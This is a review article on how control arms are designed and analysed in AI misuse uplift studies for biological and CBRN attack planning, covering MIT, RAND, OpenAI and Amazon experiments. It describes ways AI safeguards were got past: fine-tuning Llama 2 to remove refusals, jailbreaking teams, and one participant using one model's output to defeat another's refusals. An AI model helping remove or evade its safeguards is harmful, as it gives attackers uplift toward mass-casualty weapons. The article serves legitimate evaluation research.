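# Control conditions in AI misuse uplift studies, 2023 to 2025

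## What a control arm measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than without one (the *uplift*). Dual-use work, which includes much of microbiology and most of computer security, has both legitimate and harmful purposes. The models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tasks have come mostly from biology, where the worry is that a model could help an untrained person make or release a pathogen, and from cybersecurity, where it could help someone break into computers.

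AI developers, government institutes, research organisations and universities ran misuse uplift studies between 2023 and 2025. The results matter because the large developers have published safety frameworks that require further assessment or stronger safeguards for a model that gives people too much help with misuse.

Most uplift studies use the design of randomised medical trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a *treatment arm*, which has the model under test, or a *control arm*, which does not. Control participants still have other resources, such as a search engine, papers or perhaps another chatbot. If those resources improve, the measured uplift shrinks, even if the model has not changed. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviewees described control arms that had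 only basic web search and others that could consult human experts or alternative software.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. When uplift is defined as a difference from a control arm, it can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

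### Dangerous answers and marginal risk

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it dangerous questions and have an expert grade the answers. Good answers show that the model has the knowledge, but not that it makes anyone more capable. The same facts may be in a textbook, and a would-be attacker may lack something other than facts.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put this point in the form that later work adopted. They wrote during a dispute over whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a trained model on their own machines. One group of researchers had shown that an openly released model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and another had pointed out that the information was already on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that both sides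 ask about *marginal risk*, the additional risk the model creates for society relative to a stated reference point, such as older technology or closed models. Some of the same people had already urged this in a slightly earlier policy brief, according to the proceedings of a 2024 meeting at Columbia University, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out a framework with six steps: name the threat, describe the risk that exists without the model, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the marginal risk, assess how easily defenders could respond to it, and state the assumptions. The paper applies the framework to seven published analyses of misuse and rates six as incomplete. The biosecurity analysis did not describe the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. An uplift study with a control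 arm supplies only some of the evidence for the fourth step, because society's risk also depends on how many people try and on what stands in their way.

Amazon has since shown that a model can give good answers without providing material uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had more than 500 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a pre-release model and some with a traditional search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model, and also rated the quality of the model's instruction. In the chemical domain 69% of the rated cases reached expert level, and in the radiological domain 68%, so the two domains would have looked equally worrying from the answers alone. Only the radiological domain showed what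 the team had defined as material uplift.

The team counted a gain only if it was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and appeared both when participants wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan. So smaller gains may well exist in the other domains.

### The possible comparisons

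A study with no control arm records what people can do with the model. If 45% of them succeed, they may have learned everything they needed from the model, or nothing. The study can still be useful if nearly everyone fails even with the model, because then the model cannot have added much at that task in that time.

Participants in an *internet-only control* may use the web but no generative AI. Comparing them with participants who use the model measures how much more people can do with it than with a search engine. The difference includes all the help that older chatbots already gave. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, safety testers often use such a control, though designing one involves many choices and a realistic baseline is hard to simulate. The control also works only to the extent that researchers can prevent *contamination*,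 which occurs when control participants use AI by accident or against the rules.

An *existing-AI control* may use the web and AI models already available to the public. This is the relevant comparison for a release decision, because the developer wants to know what the new model would add to the tools an attacker already has.

If public models help people at all, a gain over an existing-AI control implies at least as large a gain over an internet-only control, and a convincing null result against an internet-only control implies a null result against an existing-AI control. The reverse inferences don't hold, because a model can provide a large gain over a search engine but none over last year's chatbot.

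### Measuring the gap

When a task ends in success or failure, researchers can express uplift in three ways. The success rate is $p_T$ in the treatment arm and $p_C$ in the control arm.

- Difference in success rates: $p_T - p_C$
- Risk ratio: $\dfrac{p_T}{p_C}$
- Odds ratio: $\dfrac{p_T/(1-p_T)}{p_C/(1-p_C)}$

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. ("Risk" in "risk ratio" is medical vocabulary and means only a probability.)

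In a hypothetical study, 20% of people with only the internet complete a task, compared with 35% of those who also have an ordinary public model and 45% of those with the new model.

| Invented comparison | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model (45%) against internet-only control (20%) | 25 points | 2.25 | 3.27 |
| New model (45%) against existing-AI control (35%) | 10 points | 1.29 | 1.52 |

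Both rows describe the same model, task and treatment-arm performance. It would be correct to report either that the model "more than doubles" success or that it "adds ten points." The rows differ by what the public model had already contributed, which was 15 points or a risk ratio of 1.75. Including that contribution reconciles them, since 15 + 10 = 25 and 1.75 × 1.29 = 2.25, allowing for rounding.

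The difference in success rates is the most useful of the three measures for counting harm, since it gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try. A risk ratio leaves out the starting rate, so a rise from 20% to 45% and a rise from 0.2% to 0.45% both give 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but much larger when success is common. For the rise from 20% to 45% it is 3.27, and a reader who takes this as a risk ratio overstates the effect by nearly half. Researchers report odds ratios mainly because logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly.

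A stronger control arm also means the study needs more participants. In the invented example, detecting the 25-point gap over the internet-only control takes about 54 participants per arm, and detecting the 10-point gap over the existing-AI control takes about 376. These figures come from the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in all. With two equal arms, a study that size would probably detect the 25-point gap but would detect the 10-point gap only about one time in five. A finding of "no significant uplift" over an existing-AI control is therefore weak evidence of no uplift unless the study was large. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its draft guidelines *Managing Misuse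 Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), calls for samples big enough to rule out an effect of worrying size, which is a more demanding standard than failing to find one.

### Floor effects, study designs and refusals

A *floor effect* arises when a task is so hard that scores are low in every arm, which makes differences hard to see and ratios unstable. Suppose 1 of 50 control participants and 3 of 50 treatment participants succeed. The risk ratio is 3. One more success in the control arm would cut it to 1.5, and one fewer would make it undefined, because the denominator would be zero. A null result at the floor may only mean that the participants had too little time. A very high success rate in the control arm also causes problems, because it limits how large the risk ratio can be. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. NIST recommends several measures, including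 speed, because completion of the whole task can miss real changes in ability.

In a *between-subjects design*, each participant works in only one arm. In a *within-subjects design*, each participant works both with and without the model and so serves as their own comparison. This removes the noise from differences in talent, so a smaller study can reach the same precision. The drawback is that people learn from the first round. Researchers can vary the order, but participants who start with the model can still use what it told them when they work without it.

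The Amazon trial used both designs. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, a second group planned once without it, and a third planned once with it. The between-subjects comparison, which sets the third group against everyone's first-day work without the model, is sound. The within-subjects comparison is flawed because nobody revised a plan on a second day without the model, so any improvement mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day's work. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues read this as a sign that creating a plan and refining one are different abilities. They may be right, but the two comparisons also differ in how much time people had.

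Measured uplift also depends on which version of the model is tested. Models sold to the public refuse many harmful requests, and every refusal in the treatment arm lowers the measured uplift. NIST notes that a model will often comply once someone rewords the request. Some developers therefore test a *helpful-only model*, a version that answers harmful requests without refusing, to learn what an attacker who got past the safeguards could gain. If the treatment arm has a helpful-only version of the new model while the control arm has ordinary chatbots that refuse, the trial cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of missing refusals. Safeguards can make a large difference to the verdict. After Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters, the same tests no longer put the model over the threshold.

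### How official and industry documents define the baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, the comparison group inside one study, from the *baseline*, the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Policy documents mostly define baselines and leave researchers to define the control arm.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* was a second public draft, written by the agency's AI Safety Institute and open for comment until 15 March 2025. By its own definition, it covers only the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. Its risk assessment passage advises developers to measure marginal risk against the tools that attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", which, taken literally, calls for an existing-AI control. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes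 an uplift study simply as a comparison of people with and without model assistance, and gives internet use and bioinformatics software as examples of current resources. A research team could therefore cite the document to support a control arm with existing AI models or one without them.

AI developers also differ on the baseline. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports a consensus among them that a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with little scientific training significant help in acquiring, making or using a biological weapon, "compared to other available resources". The member companies' frameworks, as the Forum listed them in May 2025, differ on what those resources are. OpenAI compared against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, Anthropic against "2023-level online resources", and Amazon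 against other publicly available research or tools, with no year given. The wording for Google DeepMind and Microsoft named no comparison.

These phrases imply different control arms. The tools of 2021 predate ChatGPT, so OpenAI's baseline corresponds to an internet-only control. The public could already use ChatGPT in 2023, but Anthropic's phrase doesn't specify whether chatbots count as online resources. Amazon's baseline changes as publicly available tools improve.

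The Frontier Model Forum sets out the case for both a current baseline and one fixed at a past year. A current baseline measures the marginal risk at the time of the study, but it creates what the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost": each new model looks like a small step beyond the last, while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. In the invented example, the maker of the first public model would report a risk ratio of 1.75 over the web, and the maker of the new model would report 1.29 over the first. Neither would report the new model's ratio of 2.25 over the web alone. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but over time it reflects the choices attackers really face less well, and no researcher can give participants the web as it stood in 2021. The Forum left open which baseline is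 right.

A trial's control arm may not match the baseline a company has put in writing. Gupta and colleagues kept Amazon's definition of uplift as improvement over what people can achieve with other public research or tools. By 2026 those tools plainly included capable chatbots, but the control participants had a traditional search engine. This choice strengthens the finding of no material uplift in three domains, since a control arm with chatbots would probably have narrowed the gap further. In the radiological domain, it is unclear how much of the gain participants could also have got from a public chatbot.

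## From no control arm to RAND's internet-only teams

Some of the earliest evidence that chatbots could help people misuse biology came from experiments with no control arm. A group around Kevin Esvelt at the MIT Media Lab ran two such experiments in 2023. Policy papers cited the first as evidence of danger before anyone had tested what the same participants could do with a search engine.

### Two exercises at MIT

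*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour session in an MIT course. Non-scientist students and instructors, none with graduate training in the sciences, worked in three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer for chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard, and participants could also search the web on their own devices. They tried to get the chatbots to guide them through choosing and obtaining an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

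Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses, pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and offered general advice on how someone without laboratory skills might proceed. Soice and colleagues thought none of the four was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly start one if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and they doubted that the other three would spread well enough. They still concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They wanted outside experts to evaluate every model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it.

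In their methods section, Soice and colleagues call the session a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. Since the participants also had search engines, those reports can't show how much came from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues also remarked that the chatbots had suggested the same protocols an expert would pick, and that these were so detailed that a chatbot's guidance was hardly needed. A web search might have turned up the same protocols.

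Four months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment on open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The experiment used two versions of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had recently published. "Base" was the ordinary chat version, and "Spicy" was a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything, at a cost of about $200.

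The 17 participants came from the Boston area and ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to work out whether a terrorist could obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, with instructions to be open about their pretended intentions. They put their questions to both models, used either model's answer to write the next question, and searched the web for papers and other material. Eleven asked only overtly malicious questions, as instructed.

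Base almost always refused such questions, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant called Spicy much more helpful. The researchers compared the chat logs with a checklist, which they had privately drawn up from published sources, of the information a person would need. No participant found everything on it, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release.

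The blatant questions simulated that future. A Base model that refuses every blatant request behaves like a later model with near-perfect safeguards, and Spicy behaves like that later model with its safeguards removed. So the comparison measures how much refusals matter against an attacker who never lies. It cannot measure how much a model helps beyond the web, because every participant had both models and the web throughout. The researchers also did not keep the two models apart, and one participant used advice from Spicy to get past Base's refusals.

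An attacker who lied would probably have found a smaller gap between Base and Spicy. In the classroom exercise, a group that said it was worried about laboratory accidents received no refusals. Gopal and colleagues found in their own tests that Base had the same capabilities as Spicy, though eliciting them took laborious prompting.

### The search-engine objection

Critics asked why nobody in either study had worked with a search engine alone. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) had traced every biological citation in a policy paper on open models and found that the evidence came largely from the classroom exercise. 1a3orn argued that a case against open models must show both that people could not easily get the same information elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon.

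After a few searches, 1a3orn thought even a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material from the classroom exercise. This was an informal check by someone arguing a case, so it doesn't settle much, but Soice and colleagues had not reported even that. The hackathon has the same weakness. The researchers built their checklist from published sources, so experts could evidently find the information online, but nobody had tested how much of it a non-expert could find in three hours.

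Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection in their paper, where they deny claiming that models supply information people could not get otherwise. They argue that models save non-experts from searching many web pages and let them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." 1a3orn replied that one could write the same paragraph about Google search replacing print journals, and that few people would ban search engines for that reason.

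The parody is effective against the policy conclusion but less so against the claim about ease, since search engines may also have made misuse a little easier. A control arm could have shown whether chatbots make it easier still, and by how much, because people with a tool that makes a task easier should get further in the same three hours than people without it.

Replies from the authors' side conceded most of this. A co-author who posts on the forum LessWrong as a g agreed that the paper did not really answer whether current open models were worse than internet search, and said the team was uncertain about that. The team had discussed a search-engine control before the hackathon and decided against it. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of some of the authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, called the paper "undecided" about what it was communicating. In the comments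 on *Propaganda or Science*, another SecureBio employee hoped for a version of the study with a control group that had no language model. They also pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That may explain the researchers' confidence, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

1a3orn went further and argued that research of this kind could never have found that open models are fine. That is too strong. None of the 17 participants assembled a workable plan even with Spicy, which was mildly reassuring about Llama 2. But they had little time, and when the researchers asked Spicy for the missing pieces, it supplied them. The design could not turn partial success into a measure of uplift. Models have improved enormously since 2023, and it was sensible to forecast that they would, but the hackathon was not evidence for that forecast.

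### RAND adds a control arm

RAND already had a study with a control arm under way. It published the results in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. The researchers wrote four scenarios, in which the attacker was a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. Twelve teams of three, which the report calls red cells, played the attackers and each wrote a plan for a biological attack. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, far more than the few hours at MIT.

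Each scenario had one team with only the internet, one with the internet and a model labeled LLM A, and one with the internet and LLM B. Random assignment put four teams in the control arm and eight in the treatment arm. Mouton and colleagues did not name the models, to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products. They describe their results as applying to the models of summer 2023.

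The participants were researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, not novices. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. Some participants lacked detailed knowledge of past biological attacks, and the study tested whether a model could supply that knowledge better than the internet.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, whoever had given a plan its lowest score explained why, then whoever had given the highest did the same, and after discussion everyone submitted a final score. The biologists' scores gave a plan's biological feasibility $b$ and the security experts' scores its operational feasibility $o$. The main outcome was *viability*, the geometric mean of the two:

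$$v = \sqrt{b \times o}$$

This penalises plans that score unevenly. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2.

### What the internet-only teams could use

All the teams could use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web or print materials. The teams with a model reached it through a custom chat interface.

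Mouton and colleagues describe the control teams as having only internet access, but they do not say whether those teams could open a public chatbot in a browser. Several were available by the summer of 2023. They also say that every team received an information packet with a two-page introduction to AI assistants, including tips on getting around safeguards. Read literally, that includes the four internet-only teams, which would have had no use for the tips if they were not allowed to use AI. The wording may just be loose, but it leaves unclear whether the control teams worked entirely without AI. Any AI use by those teams would have narrowed the gap between the arms.

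The ban on print may have favoured the treatment arm. No team could open a printed textbook, but developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include textbooks, so a team with a model might still get some of a textbook's contents from it. The ban on sources in other languages could work the same way. Either effect would inflate the measured uplift.

The inference is sound in principle, but several things suggest the effect was small here. The rule covered print, and much of the relevant literature is online. One LLM A team said its model didn't seem to have anything beyond the literature. Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no output that gave the treatment teams critical information they could not have found online. Textbook knowledge should also help most with the biology, where teams with models scored lower than teams without them (3.38 against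 4.13). Because the researchers did not name the models, outsiders can't check which texts they were trained on.

If the rules favoured RAND's teams with models, the fact that those teams still did no better slightly strengthens the case for no uplift. The same rules would be a serious weakness in a study that did find uplift, because a real attacker can buy a textbook.

### The scores

The table gives the average scores of the twelve teams. The p-values in brackets are for the difference between each row and the internet-only teams. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

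| Teams | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.06 |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 (0.87) | 3.63 (0.68) | 3.94 (0.14) |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 (0.25) | 3.13 (0.22) | 2.81 (0.56) |
| Both models together (8 teams) | 3.30 (0.64) | 3.38 (0.37) | 3.38 (0.41) |

On average, the plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The largest gain, LLM A's 0.88 points on operational feasibility, was not significant either. No plan reached the top third of the scale, which the experts reserved for satisfactory plans.

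This is weak evidence of no uplift. The twelve teams' published scores give a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.25 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. But one point is about where a difference becomes significant in a sample like this, so the study had only an even chance of detecting a true effect of that size. For the usual 80% chance, the models would have had to add about 1.4 points, raising the average plan from 3.5 to almost 5.

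With only four control teams, one unusual team can also change the result a lot. The three-person internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and got the lowest viability score in the control arm (2.99). Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Without the fourth scenario, the teams with models trail the internet-only teams by about 0.57 points on average instead of 0.22, which is still well within the noise.

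The debriefs help explain why the models added so little. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to ordinary searching, which made them nearly a second control group. One said it had "defaulted to using Google instead." LLM B refused less, but it was slow and its answers needed checking, and one team thought the net effect might be neutral. The LLM B team in the first scenario praised its model and said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest viability score of the twelve (1.98). That is a reason to discount the hackathon participants' reports of how helpful Spicy had been.

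### Team composition and the extra teams

RAND added three more teams to the third scenario. Two of them, called crimson cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One used LLM A and scored 2.12, the third-lowest score among all 15 teams. The other used LLM B and had the lowest score, 1.25.

The crimson cells were the closest the study came to testing novices. Their low scores show that a 2023 model did not make up for missing expertise. But no inexperienced team worked with the internet alone as a control, so the scores can't show whether the model helped a little.

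RAND added the last team, the black cell, after seeing other teams struggle with refusals. Its members were highly experienced with language models and skilled at *jailbreaking* (getting a model to answer requests it is trained to refuse). They lacked biological and operational experience, but their plan, made with LLM B, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Only four experts scored it, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would have put it second, behind an LLM A team in the second scenario that scored 5.11.

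Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs, talked to the team and concluded that the black cell owed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature. They also found that it had not relied on the model or on jailbreaks for the core of its operational plan, so they did not read its success as uplift that appears once someone gets past the safeguards. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of* suggested that people who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or that the score was noise. Results from one team aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

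In the third scenario, three teams used the same model for the same task and scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a spread far larger than the average difference of 0.22 between the arms. RAND cautioned that differences in the team members' background, skills, approach and focus were probably a much greater source of variation than access to a model. Random assignment does not favour either arm on average, but with four teams in one arm and eight in the other, it cannot be relied on to balance these differences between the arms.

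### How far the RAND result reaches

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND had published the report with the claim that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although the experiment had tested only the writing of plans. He also regretted that RAND had not named the models, because other researchers could not compare results by model. Mouton and colleagues are more careful in the report itself, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder than writing it.

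RAND's study had an internet-only control arm, but it also left out models without safeguards, the kind that had worried Gopal and colleagues. The hackathon had used an unrestricted model but had no control arm, so neither study compared an unrestricted model with the internet alone. The forum commenter proposed rerunning RAND's experiment with an open model stripped of its safeguards.

RAND has since published a very different assessment by other researchers, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue, partly from past cases, that current models do raise the risk. They also warn that safety assessments can be falsely reassuring when they assume that an attacker needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words.

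## OpenAI's 2024 study of experts and students with GPT-4

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which provided the missing comparison between an unrestricted model and the internet alone, but only for trained biologists. The study also included students, who used a different version of the model. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model had begun to make dangerous biological information easier to get than it already was on the web.

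### Tasks and grading

The study had 100 participants. Fifty were experts with biology PhDs and professional experience in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle physical biological materials. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to a control arm with the internet and half to a treatment arm with the internet and GPT-4, so each arm had 25 experts and 25 students. Everyone worked alone.

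Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had also supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote five tasks that followed the stages of an attack from the first idea to release. Each task called for a written answer and concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. Participants did the tasks in random order in a session of up to five hours. Half finished in a little over three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classes both this study and RAND's exercise as studies of text-based planning and information retrieval.

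An expert from Gryphon graded the answers against a rubric without knowing which participants had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the grades. *Accuracy*, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained every key step. *Completeness* measured whether it contained the practical details needed for those steps, and *innovation* measured whether it contained anything new. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

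A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, since a real attempt would have failed there. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing. This adds noise, and it means that a model could raise a score a lot by supplying one early step, or not at all by supplying several late ones.

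### The control rule

Control participants could use what they already knew and the whole web, including databases, articles and search engines, but not any generative AI. OpenAI told them that it would disqualify anyone who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, another company's models, or AI built into search engines, such as Bard and Google's Search Generative Experience. This internet-only control had an explicit boundary, which RAND's report lacks.

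OpenAI describes enforcement in much more detail for the experts than for the students. Experts worked at a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. For the students, OpenAI says only that the sessions were live and proctored. It does not say whether students came to a site or worked from home, or whether anyone could see their screens.

The students were also more likely to break the ban, since about half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may find it easier to break the rules in an AI uplift study than in many other human trials. OpenAI's ban also could not keep out web pages that others had written with a chatbot. OpenAI mentions no violations, so contamination is only a possibility.

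### Two groups with two different models

In the treatment arm, experts used a helpful-only research version of GPT-4, while students used the public version because OpenAI judged the research version too sensitive to give to anyone but its vetted experts.

| Group | Model in the treatment arm | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Helpful-only GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
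| Students | Public GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The gains are differences in average score on the ten-point scales. They don't establish that GPT-4 helped experts more than three times as much as students, because the two groups differed both in training and in whether their model refused. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who wrote a critique of the study, comes close to that conclusion when he says that the non-experts "aren't so much to be worried about" but that the experts really do seem to have had help.

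OpenAI's keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations with the model and about 1% of the experts', and students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists and being more likely to cite web addresses, some of them invented.

Each figure is still a fair comparison within its own group. The students' figure estimates how much the public product added to web access for people with some background in biology, and the experts' figure estimates how much an unrestricted model added for people with extensive background. Neither covers novices using an unrestricted model. The students were not strictly novices, since their median age was 25 and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than expected. For that reason, it declined to compare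 them with the experts or generalise from them.

Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or run data analysis, again for security reasons. OpenAI thought these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. Participants in the treatment arm could search the web themselves, so the missing tools may have made only a modest difference, but their absence would have lowered uplift for both experts and students.

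OpenAI used a better design to test its next major model. *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that experts and novices were randomly assigned to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Using the same three arms for both groups makes it possible to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise. But OpenAI gave the pass rates only in a chart and did not make clear whether participants with GPT-4o could also use the web. One forum writer, in a post titled *GPT-4o system card*, thought the chart showed a clear boost that OpenAI had not stated, and was puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts. If that pattern is real, the questions may test search skill more than knowledge of biology. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk in this area.

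### Were the gains significant?

OpenAI reported that none of its differences were statistically significant. It had compared the two arms on every measure, for each task and in each group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and with that many, a few will look significant by luck. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be

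$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

To limit false positives from running many tests, OpenAI used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It does not say how many tests it counted. If it counted all 50, each p-value had to fall below 0.001. With 25 people per arm, a difference would need to be well over one standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people) to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. For a single uncorrected test, about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects.

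In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote follows a sentence about both groups, so it is unclear which difference OpenAI means, but the experts' gain is more likely because it is much larger. Assessing only total accuracy loosens the significance threshold, and the total across five tasks is a steadier measure of a person's performance than the score on any one task.

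Marcus focused on the footnote, arguing that the correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He said this study had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people are more accurate with a language model. He argued that OpenAI had understated its result, probably by accident. He worked from the published tables and did not reanalyze the raw scores.

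Statistical writing on the correction mostly supports him. According to *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), researchers need the stricter threshold for a joint claim, such as that a treatment affects at least one of several outcomes, but not for a decision about one hypothesis. Even *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a defence of the method, recommends counting only the measures that define success. If OpenAI had named total accuracy and total completeness in each group as its measures of success, it would have had four tests and a threshold of 0.0125.

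It is less clear that total accuracy was the only natural choice. OpenAI put accuracy first and based its threshold of concern on it, which supports Marcus, but it gave no sign of having committed to a single test in advance. Anyone who picks total accuracy after seeing that it is significant is also, to some extent, choosing the test to fit the result. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only improvement, so they were already more lenient than the usual two-sided tests. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and one preregistered test, which would settle the matter.

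Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 25 experts in each arm did all five tasks, so if the treatment arm happened to get slightly better experts, that would push all five results in the same direction.

He also pointed out that on one task 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it, which he described as four times the success rate. This is a floor effect, since so few experts in the control group succeeded that one more success there would have cut the risk ratio from 4 to 2. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

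The unrestricted model most likely made the experts' written answers somewhat more accurate, though the study could not estimate precisely by how much. I would therefore not read the results as showing no effect. Completeness is harder to interpret, because language models write at length while people searching the web do not always note down every detail they find. The students' results provide little evidence either way.

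The size of the gain matters as well as its statistical significance, and OpenAI did not know how large a gain should cause concern. The experts' gain of 0.88 would fall just short of the minimum that Amazon later set. OpenAI also argued that a missed danger in this field may do far more harm than a false alarm, while standard statistical methods are mostly designed to prevent false alarms. This is a good argument against the statistical correction that OpenAI used.

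Most later accounts omit the footnote. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists the study under "no statistically significant uplift", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites it as finding a mild, non-significant gain. Walsh mentions the dispute but writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, which goes further than OpenAI's statement about total accuracy.

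### What participants found without AI

OpenAI examined the participants' search histories and concluded that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. A quick search was enough to find published methods and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous agents. Participants with GPT-4 visited fewer web pages, but they did not finish faster or rate the tasks as easier.

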